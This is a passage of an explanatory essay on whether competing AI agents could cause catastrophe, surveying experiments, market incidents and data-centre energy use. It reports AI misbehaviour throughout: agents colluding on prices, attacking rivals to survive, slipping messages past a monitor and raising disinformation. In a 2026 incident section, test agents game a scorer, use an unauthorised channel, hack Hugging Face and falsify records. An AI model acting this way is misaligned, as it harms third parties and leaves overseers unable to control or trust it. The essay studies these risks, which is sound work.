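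The survey by Clarke and colleagues also provides little evidence about competition. Any of its scenarios could happen with or without competing agents, and it had no separate option for AI-run firms that outbid people. 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely a takeover by a single system was since joining the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first.

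In a discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on the forum LessWrong, the survey's organisers advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The scenarios could overlap, and the definition of an AI catastrophe was so broad that it technically included a nuclear war that a better AI system would have prevented. The answers are also six years old, and the list of scenarios was incomplete even then. Some respondents described scenarios that were not on the list, most of which nobody had written about publicly.

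## Experiments in which programs and AI agents compete for scarce resources

Experiments let researchers observe how competing agents behave, which scenarios have to assume, but only in small and simple settings. The earliest experiments used self-copying programs far simpler than language models, and they come closest to a direct test of the argument from natural selection.

### Programs that evolve to beat each other

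*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) traces this research back to Tierra, a system that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray's programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, in a shared memory where they competed for processor time. He gave them no other task. Parasitic programs evolved that were too short to copy themselves, so they ran their neighbours' copying instructions instead. A later system called Avida gave each program its own private memory and rewarded programs for carrying out logical tasks, and the programs evolved to carry out complex ones.

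Selection in Tierra was blind in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because nobody chose which programs survived. It produced programs that freeloaded on others without intending to exploit them. Selection in Avida was closer to domestication, because its designers decided what to reward.

Kumar and colleagues used a language model to drive this kind of evolution in Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs called warriors. The warriors share a memory, typically a ring of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. The last one running wins. A warrior can plant an instruction that crashes any rival that executes it, copy itself to other parts of the memory, or search for rivals before attacking.

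The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write new warriors and modify existing ones, and kept the versions that did best in simulated battles. In each round, they evolved a warrior to beat the winners of earlier rounds. A warrior earned points for as long as it stayed alive, and earned them faster as its opponents died.

Without evolution, a warrior written by the language model beat only 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors on average. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each human warrior. Together, the specialists beat 89.1% of the human warriors, but a single specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Warriors that evolved against a growing series of opponents did better against warriors they had not evolved against, and one of them beat about 80% of the human warriors.

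Each of the 96 runs of this second kind began with a different warrior, but the winners came to behave more alike across runs while their code stayed as varied as before. Warriors that split into many parallel threads tended to do best, because an opponent has to stop every thread to kill them. This is a little like Hendrycks's claim that selection favours agents that are hard to shut down. But the convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics across many runs. The researchers had also chosen a score that rewarded survival and the death of rivals, so they were breeding the warriors to fight rather than letting them evolve without human direction.

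### Five agents and 20 units of computing power

Most recent experiments leave out evolution and give language models something scarce to share. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server. The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and each did better work with more computing power. The server could supply 20 units in each round (the unit is the teraflop, a trillion calculations a second). Each agent asked for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to 20 or less, every agent got what it asked for. If they came to more than 20, each agent received

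request × (20 / total requests)².

If all five ask for 8, the total is 40. The fraction in brackets is one half and its square is one quarter, so each agent receives 2. If all five ask for 4, the total is 20, so there is no reduction and each receives 4, twice as much as when they ask for 8.

Each agent can still gain by asking for more. If one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, the total is 24. The greedy agent then receives 8 × (20/24)², or 5.56, and each of the others receives 2.78. The rule gives one agent these amounts:

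| What the other four ask for | It asks for 4 | It asks for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each | 4.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 each | 1.23 | 2.00 |

Asking for 8 is better in both rows, and in every other combination. Suppose an agent asks for *x* and the other four ask for a total of *Y*. Once the combined total passes 20, the agent receives 400*x* / (*x* + *Y*)², which increases with *x* as long as *x* is smaller than *Y*. The other four must each ask for at least 2, so *Y* is always at least 8. An agent that cares only about its own supply should therefore always ask for the maximum, 8. If all five do this, each receives 2.

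As in Tullock's contest, an agent's share of the power equals its share of the requests. This rule is harsher because the supply shrinks as requests grow. The server supplies 400 divided by the total of all requests, so when the total rises from 20 to 40, the supply falls from 20 to 10.

Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, each for five rounds. One set told the agents to put their own work first and avoiding the reduction second. Another reversed this order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The agents wasted the most power when told to put their own work first. But they wasted some under all three sets of instructions, even though they received a report on the waste after each round. Some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back.

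The first result is unsurprising, since the agents were instructed to put themselves first and the payoffs rewarded them for it. Agents instructed to put the whole system first still asked for too much, which is more informative, although they had no direct way to negotiate and only five rounds to learn. A limit of 4 units per agent would have solved the problem immediately, and Huang and colleagues suggest such systems may need hard limits of this kind.

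### Fishing from a shared lake

Agents may do better if they can talk to each other. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model fish from a lake for twelve months. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish never recover.

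When the lake holds its full 100 tons, each of the five agents can safely take 10 tons a month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, a fifth more, 40 tons remain and grow to only 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons again and empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. They ran each problem five times for each model. The results for six of the models were:

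| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 |

The researchers attributed most of the failures to poor foresight, because many models couldn't work out how their catches would affect the group later. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents also survived longer. Discussion, most of which was negotiation, reduced overuse by 21%. Poor foresight is a different problem from the one in the server experiment, where an agent could understand the rule perfectly and still have a reason to ask for too much.

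The agents also lasted longer when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which used the same simulation, gives the wording of this prompt. The prompt includes a warning that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The improvement may therefore be due as much to this figure as to moral reasoning.

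Cooperation was also fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined them. The researchers told the newcomer to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted all twelve months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and each agent's average total catch fell by almost half. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The result depends on role play, since the researchers told the newcomer to be greedy. But an owner could give a real agent the same instruction, so the result is still relevant to agents that compete on behalf of rival owners.

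Researchers are still extending GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is about agents that govern a commons in the simulation themselves, and it cites other recent work in which agents had elected leaders, sanctions or reputations.

### Seven agents that cannot talk

Many devices will have to share a resource without discussing it. For example, several self-driving cars may each have to decide whether to head for the same charging station. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a simple version of this problem. In each round, seven agents chose whether to try for a resource or hold back. The resource could serve between one and six agents, depending on the experiment, but the agents didn't know this limit or how many others there were. If the resource could serve everyone who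 tried, those who tried gained a point and those who held back lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed.

The agents ran on six small language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two agents used the same model. Each model saw how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Code outside the model turned this prediction into *f*, the forecast chance that the resource would not be overloaded. The code then combined *f* with the agent's disposition *p*, a number between 0 and 1:

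chance of trying = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

If *f* is 70%, an agent with a *p* of 1 follows the forecast and tries 70% of the time. An agent with a *p* of 0 does the opposite and tries 30% of the time. In some populations, each agent could also learn by adjusting its *p* based on its results.

When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, independent coin flips caused the least overload. The other populations, from less overload to more, were different models that didn't learn, different models that learned and formed groups, different models that learned without forming groups, and identical models that learned. When the resource could serve more than about 60% of the agents, the two populations that combined different models with learning almost never overloaded it. Johnson ran each experiment with different models 20 times for 500 rounds and calculated the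 results for coin flips and identical models mathematically.

Learning can raise overload because agents that react to the same history may all change their behaviour together. Seven identical agents can end up either all trying to use the resource or all holding back. Among agents that learned, different models overloaded the resource less than identical ones did, which fits the earlier warning that copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Johnson concludes that differences between models also raise overload when the resource is scarce, which is true in comparison with agents that decide by coin flip but not with identical agents that learned.

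Groups reduced overload under scarcity because they kept all seven agents from moving together. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. When the resource could serve two agents, adding groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points. Johnson explains this through the variance of demand, or how much demand varies from round to round. A group that moves together contributes the square of its size to the variance, so this split gives at most 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, whereas all seven agents moving together give 7² = 49. But a group of three still overloads a resource that can serve only two. When the resource can serve four or more, a whole group fits, and groups slightly worsen the results by leaving some capacity unused.

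Johnson wrote the rules by which agents joined and left these groups, so the experiment shows what groups would do but not that agents would form them on their own. The comparison with coin flips is also somewhat unfair. Each coin-flipping agent tried with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so its designer had to give it two numbers that the other agents lacked. Even with those numbers, more than two agents would try in about 32% of rounds when the capacity was two.

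Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed. When the resource could serve only one agent, those that followed the forecast won 84.2% of rounds in the population with groups, although 91.5% of rounds ended in overload. This result depends on the scoring rule, which gives an agent as much credit for staying away from an overloaded resource as for being served. The winners had mostly avoided a crowd, not taken the resource from other agents.

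### Deals that leave someone out

Agents sometimes cooperate at someone else's expense. In another experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang and colleagues had agents A, B and C compete for one graphics processor. Each had to complete a job with a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The processor cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent started with $180, just enough for a first stage at the lower rate, and earned $500 for finishing that stage. The agents queued in the order A, B, C. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

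In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, and it never chose B. When A chose C, it sometimes described this as making an ally. C chose A in return in four of the six trials. If the agents ran in the order A, C, A, C, those two used all 20 cheap hours and finished. B could then do nothing, because its first stage would have cost $900. When the power cost $80 to use, the alliance tended to break down after A had finished, and fewer trials ended with an agent shut out.

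Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, but the rules made some unfairness almost inevitable. The three jobs needed 30 hours in total, so at most two could finish at the cheap price. If the agents had kept to the queue, all three would have completed their first stages in 18 hours. The remaining two cheap hours would have been too few for a second stage, and each agent would have had $500 for a stage that now cost $600. No job would have been finished, whereas the alliance, though bad for B, completed two.

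In a third experiment, the agents' cooperation harmed customers. Three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 to produce, and the seller with the lowest price won each sale. The agents could message each other over ten rounds, although no instruction mentioned fixing prices. Competition should have pushed the price down to about 10. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed high, and four of the fifteen runs met that definition.

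The agents colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the prompt added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient, reward-seeking character. Five runs are too few to measure the effect of a prompt, but the experiment shows that agents can collude without being instructed to. Frequent cooperation among agents is also not necessarily good for people, since these sellers avoided ruinous competition by keeping prices high for their customers.

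The agents were less successful at coordinating in secret. In ten runs, one agent based on GPT-4o mini tried to pass a hidden number to another while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain numbers. The number never got through. This result is modestly reassuring, because the model was weak and the agents could not agree on a code beforehand.

### Attacks when energy runs out

The language-model agents described so far could take too much or exclude a rival, but they couldn't destroy one. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents kill each other in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, used energy whether they moved or stayed still, and died when it ran out. They could collect more energy, share it, use 150 units to create offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but didn't tell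 agents to survive.

When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially. The researchers also ran larger tests on several models separately, with up to 60 agents at a time. Some models shared energy, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked other agents.

The harshest test put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour immediately would roughly double that time. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. GPT-4.1, two smaller OpenAI models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

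Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Because GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game, Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its earlier attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the rules and the danger of death were the same in both versions, so the attacks may depend more on how the model interprets the story than on a stable drive to survive.

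The percentages are also less precise than they look. They are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Even if the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

The prompt also listed killing, and the energy it would yield, among a handful of available actions. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" instead of "attack and kill". A single violent word is therefore less likely to have caused the attacks, but every version still gave the agents the option of attacking. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set an agent to work on a constrained machine that it shared with a rival process,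 but their prompt itself described the situation as a contest for resources.

Another test asked agents to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models tried to reach it in every trial when the path was safe, but four models tried in only a third of trials when the path crossed poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as self-preservation overriding a task. However, the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would die soon, so an agent might instead have turned back because it sensibly judged that it would die before reaching the treasure and fail the task.

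### Competing for an audience

AI agents can also compete for human attention, which is scarce and which people choose how to allocate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings. When the models sold products, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. When they campaigned for votes, their vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. The models behaved this way even when explicitly told to be truthful.

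This experiment comes closest, among those with language models, to the market selection Hendrycks describes, because success with an audience shaped how the models later behaved. It also bears on Cowen's suggestion that people will favour the systems that please them. The simulated audiences rewarded the models that pleased them, and those models misled them more often.

The percentages are relative, so they don't show how common disinformation was. A rise of 188.6% could be from 1 post in 100 to just under 3, or from 10 in 100 to about 29. The audiences were also simulated. Real customers can return a product, warn their friends or sue, which might reduce the advantage of deceiving them.

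### Whether stronger models cooperate better

GovSim gives the clearest evidence that more capable models share resources better, because only the most capable models kept the resource going for a full year. Other experiments suggest the opposite. Johnson reports that when he and Dhwanil Mori tested GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in his resource game, the larger, more capable models did worse. In a simulated warehouse, Huang, Jiang and colleagues assigned one agent to packing and deducted points while it waited for work. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the other agent's job in nine of ten runs, while the weaker GPT-4o mini never did. Taking over the job violated the agent's assigned role, but it was also a reasonable way to keep working.

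The energy experiment is inconclusive. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test. These two models and Gemini 2.5 Pro also continued the treasure task in every trial despite the poison, while most of the smaller models usually gave up.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the games. In GovSim, every agent should take the same amount, about 10 tons from a full lake, and the agents can discuss it. A model that understands the future better is more likely to find this answer. In Johnson's game, some agents must try while others hold back. If seven strong models reason alike and all predict a quiet round, all seven will try and the prediction will be wrong. Greater ability could therefore help in the first game and hurt in the second. In the server experiment, a better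 grasp of the rule could even make a self-interested agent ask for more.

Models differ in both ability and training, which also makes it hard to tell which one explains a difference in their behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared far more energy than GPT-4o, but this might reflect what its developer rewarded in training rather than how capable it was. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary a model's ability while keeping its training for cooperation the same.

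### What a test of catastrophe would have to include

None of these experiments measures catastrophe, partly because nobody outside the game needs the resource to live. Suppose a hospital shared the server with the five agents and asked for exactly the 2 units it needed. If each agent asked for 8, the total would be 42 and the hospital would receive 2 × (20/42)², or about 0.45. If the agents cooperated perfectly and asked for 4 each, the hospital would still receive only 1.65. The original experiment would record the second case as a complete success, because it measures only how well the agents share with each other.

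The experiments also leave out people who could respond. No operator limits the agents' requests, closes the fishery or switches off an agent that has killed another, although real owners and governments could, so the experiments might exaggerate the danger. They might also understate it, because the agents can choose only from the actions on offer. An agent in GovSim can't buy the lake, hide its catch or use this year's profit to build a bigger boat, but real competitors could do all of these.

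The results also can't be used as probabilities of attack outside the experiments. GPT-4o's attack rate of 83.3% applies to two starving agents side by side with no food anywhere. To estimate how often deployed agents would attack each other, researchers would need to know how often agents face such extreme scarcity, whether they have any means of attack, and whether anyone would stop them.

Permanence is even harder to test. In GovSim, a lake with fewer than 5 tons of fish never recovers, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to an irreversible loss. But each run starts with a full lake, and no agent keeps the power it gained in the previous run. A test of existential catastrophe would need agents that could keep their gains from one run to the next and use them to prevent people from starting again.

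## Automated markets and the AI agents of 2026

Automated systems have competed for real money for decades, and regulators and economists have studied the results closely. Most of these systems follow fixed rules or learn one narrow task, so they are far simpler than the agents in the scenarios. They also work for owners, who can usually switch them off.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about a quarter of an hour. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

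At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. The contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tracked an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's program sold a quantity each minute equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

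This rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. All this reselling counted as trading, so the selling program sped up. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If the fast firms' reselling then raised the volume to 30,000 a minute, it would sell 2,700, even if no new buyer had appeared.

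The fall spread to the stock market through arbitrage, which means profiting from a price difference between two markets. Traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) says disruption was widespread within minutes. Investors were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were having trouble finding buyers before the large sale began.

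At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's computers stopped trading for five seconds because the next orders could have set off a chain of sales at ever lower prices. The pause broke the loop between the programs. Some of the pressure to sell eased, buyers returned, and prices began to rise soon after trading resumed. The firm's program kept selling for several more minutes while prices rose, which suggests that the crash depended on how other programs reacted to its sales. The pause could work because the companies were still worth roughly what they had been that morning, so low prices attracted buyers once the loop was broken.

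Trading in individual shares had no such pause. Many trading firms shut down their own systems, and some orders then went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Shares in a few large companies sold for a cent, and others for 100,000 dollars. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, so containing the crash also took people with the authority to reverse what the programs had done.

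Regulators responded to the 2010 crash by introducing automatic halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, when prices again fell sharply, nearly 1,300 halts made it harder for traders to value funds that held the halted shares. The cause of the 2010 crash is partly disputed. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large orders he meant to cancel, and American authorities said that his orders had contributed to the crash.

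### Bots that compete for space on blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, without a central operator. On Ethereum, one of the largest, transactions go into blocks with limited space, and users offer fees to have theirs included. The order within a block also matters. If a token costs 100 dollars on one exchange and 103 on another, the first trader to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one makes 3 dollars, and the second may make nothing.

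Philip Daian and his co-authors studied the resulting competition in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). Trading programs, or bots, watched for such opportunities and repeatedly raised their fees to get ahead of each other, in what the researchers named priority gas auctions ("gas" is Ethereum's measure of the computing work in a transaction). Suppose an opportunity is worth 100 dollars and the bidding starts at 1 dollar. If each new bid must be 10% higher than the last, the fee exceeds 100 dollars after 49 raises, which bots can make in seconds. A losing bot's transaction could still enter the block, where it failed, took up space and cost its owner a fee.

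This resembles the Tullock contest, in which the losers also pay. The winner's fee is a transfer to whoever assembles the block, but the space that failed transactions occupy and the effort that goes into being fast are wasted. Daian and his co-authors also warned that if the profit from reordering transactions became large enough, the people running the computers that maintained the blockchain might gain by rewriting recent blocks, which would endanger the blockchain itself.

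In 2021 a company called Flashbots gave bots a private channel for their bids, so that they would not have to compete in public. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) found that miners, who assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time, had adopted the channel almost universally. Powerful miners were earning more than twice as much from this trade as before, while the bots' owners received a smaller share. The channel had moved much of the profit to the miners, who controlled the scarce space in each block. This gives some support to the idea that people could bargain with more capable agents for as long as they owned the data centres and power stations.

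Newer blockchains have much more space and very low fees, but this has encouraged a different kind of waste. Where bots can't see other people's transactions in advance, they send many speculative ones, most of which find no opportunity and stop. If a success earns 10 cents and an attempt costs a fiftieth of a cent, a bot can afford up to 500 attempts for every success. Halving the fee would double that number, so adding capacity may attract more attempts by lowering fees.

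Flashbots reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that such bots used more than half of computing capacity on leading blockchains of one common design, while paying less than a tenth of the fees. The company sells tools meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in the finding. The waste also depends on each network's rules. Bots would have less reason to flood a network that charged more for failed attempts or sold each opportunity in a single auction.

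### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Competing programs sometimes avoid a costly fight. The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by having simple learning programs set prices for simulated rival firms. The programs couldn't exchange messages and weren't told to collude. They tried prices more or less at random at first, then gradually came to favour those that had earned the most.

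The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% (full competition) to 100% (monopoly). Profits averaged about 85% with two competing programs, 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs also learned to punish price cuts, which made cutting unprofitable. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both returned to the high price over the following rounds.

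Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market, so it was easy to doubt that the finding applied to real shops. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad and her co-authors studied German petrol stations, many of which seem to have begun using pricing software around 2017. In areas with just two stations, profit margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% when both did. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Still, better forecasting of demand can't easily explain why margins rose only when both rivals adopted it.

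Language models can do the same without the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and that small changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. These agents saw only past prices and sales and, unlike the sellers in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, could not message each other.

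Customers at the petrol stations paid more even though the software was working as its owners wanted. Competition authorities can investigate the owners, but an illegal agreement is harder to prove when no person made one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

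They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised way to communicate and used it to share more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents given these targets looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road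 ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

The agents cooperated far more than they competed. One agent gave its notes to a newer copy that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer copy then directed much of the group's work and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them to volunteer.

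Some agents came into conflict over shared resources. In one message, an agent complained that another agent was blocking its group's queue and had not answered requests to pause. The agents developed signals for reserving equipment and telling others to hold off, but these didn't always work. Earlier, on 4 July, agents had unintentionally brought down a shared internal OpenAI service by using it too heavily.

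The cooperation has two likely explanations that don't involve goodwill. OpenAI believes it began when agents carried over habits from training that had taught them to work in teams. The agents also had little reason to compete, because one agent's pass took nothing away from another's and a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped them all. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would have behaved if only one could pass, or if they had worked for rival owners.

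In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were dangerous because they cooperated. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task, but they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI reports that one agent stopped because it doubted it was allowed to continue, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

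Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the failed service, which happened to erase the messages, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. By then most of the leading agents had stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Other agents went on to break into OpenAI's own systems, and the company began stopping the tests on 19 July.

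The five-second pause in 2010 stopped the crash because nothing led the trading programs to restart it afterward. Erasing the messages did not work because the agents still had impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to keep looking for help.

The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, which were too long for three people to read. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. The agents under investigation had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. But the ability to falsify records could also make it harder for people to find out what a group of agents had done.

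### The demand for electricity

The agents at OpenAI also used processors and power that other people had paid for. Companies, not agents, now compete to buy these resources. Their managers sign the contracts, raise the money and apply for grid connections, so this competition is part of the race among developers. It still shows how much of a basic resource AI systems already use.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption by data centres focused on AI rose by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity demand. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the projection to 1,000 terawatt-hours, with AI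 accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the same outlook, puts AI's additional use at 350 terawatt-hours a year, more than Great Britain consumes.

Growth from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours in five years is about 16% a year. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at that rate after 2030 and all other use grew by 3% a year, data centres would take about 30 more years to reach half of the world's electricity use. This is only an extrapolation, and the IEA says shortages of chips, memory and electrical equipment already limit growth. Agents might remove those limits if they could build power stations and chip factories themselves, which today's agents can't do.

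The pressure is greater in a few places. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can currently deliver, although companies won't build all of them. Where supply is tight, new demand can raise household electricity prices, as in the earlier example. A large new customer can also lower prices by sharing the fixed costs, if power stations have spare capacity. Governments decide who pays for new power lines, and they could charge the data centres instead of households.

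The IEA also reports that demand from the servers in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so operators are installing large batteries to protect the supply. According to the IEA, attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones. Data centres can therefore become military targets without any competition among AI agents.

### What would be different if agents acted for themselves

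In most of these cases, somebody owned what the programs needed and could take it away. The exchange could stop trading, Hugging Face could cancel the agents' access, and OpenAI could end the test. If an agent used money it had earned to rent servers from several companies in different countries, perhaps no single supplier could stop it. Ethereum is partly like this, because no single company can switch it off. But every trading bot still has an owner, who collects the profit and can be taxed, sued or persuaded.

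The speed of a failure also mattered less than whether a safeguard was ready. In 2010, a pause that an engineer had programmed in advance took effect 13 minutes after the large sale began. At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the first message on the main board and the decision to begin shutting down the tests. The nature of the agents did not make that delay inevitable, since people had already seen some of the warning signs. But an automatic pause is harder to design for agents, because an exchange can watch a single price, while agents can do harm in many ways that nobody has thought to measure.

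None of the cases came close to a global catastrophe. The flash crash briefly removed about a trillion dollars from the value of American shares, a tenth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion upper marker, and most of it returned the same afternoon. These cases are weak evidence about larger failures, because the programs controlled little that people need to live. Pausing a futures market for five seconds harms almost nobody, but a hospital still needs power while engineers work out which agents to disconnect.

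The cases also provide little evidence about natural selection among agents. The message board allowed a kind of inheritance, since agents could learn methods from others whose runs had ended, and a technique for falsifying records spread to about 7% of the agents in the investigators' sample. But an agent that used the technique well did not leave more copies of itself. OpenAI decided how many agents to run and for how long, and agents gained no money or processors by succeeding. Feral agents would turn success into more copies of themselves, but no one has yet observed any operating in the economy.

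## How far people could keep competing agents under control

In most of the cases so far, somebody could still switch the agents off. Race models predict that rivals will give up safety to gain speed, which is a reason to doubt that this will last. The comparison with domestication is more hopeful, because it suggests that competition need not make agents dangerous if people keep choosing which ones to copy.

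People decide which models to train, copy and sell. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* lists designers, programmers, consumers and regulators among those who select AIs, and adds that companies rush to update a chatbot that encourages suicide. Agents also run on processors and electricity that people supply, so people can cut off an agent that ignores instructions. Buyers and regulators punish unsafe products, so a company may lose more from a scandal than it gains from an early release. After accidents, investigators find out what happened and companies change their designs.

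The race model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out buyers who care about safety. A team's score is its capability *c* minus its safety *s*, so precautions can only hold it back. Suppose instead that buyers reward each unit of safety with *b* units of advantage. The score becomes

*c* − *s* + *b* × *s* = *c* − (1 − *b*) × *s*.

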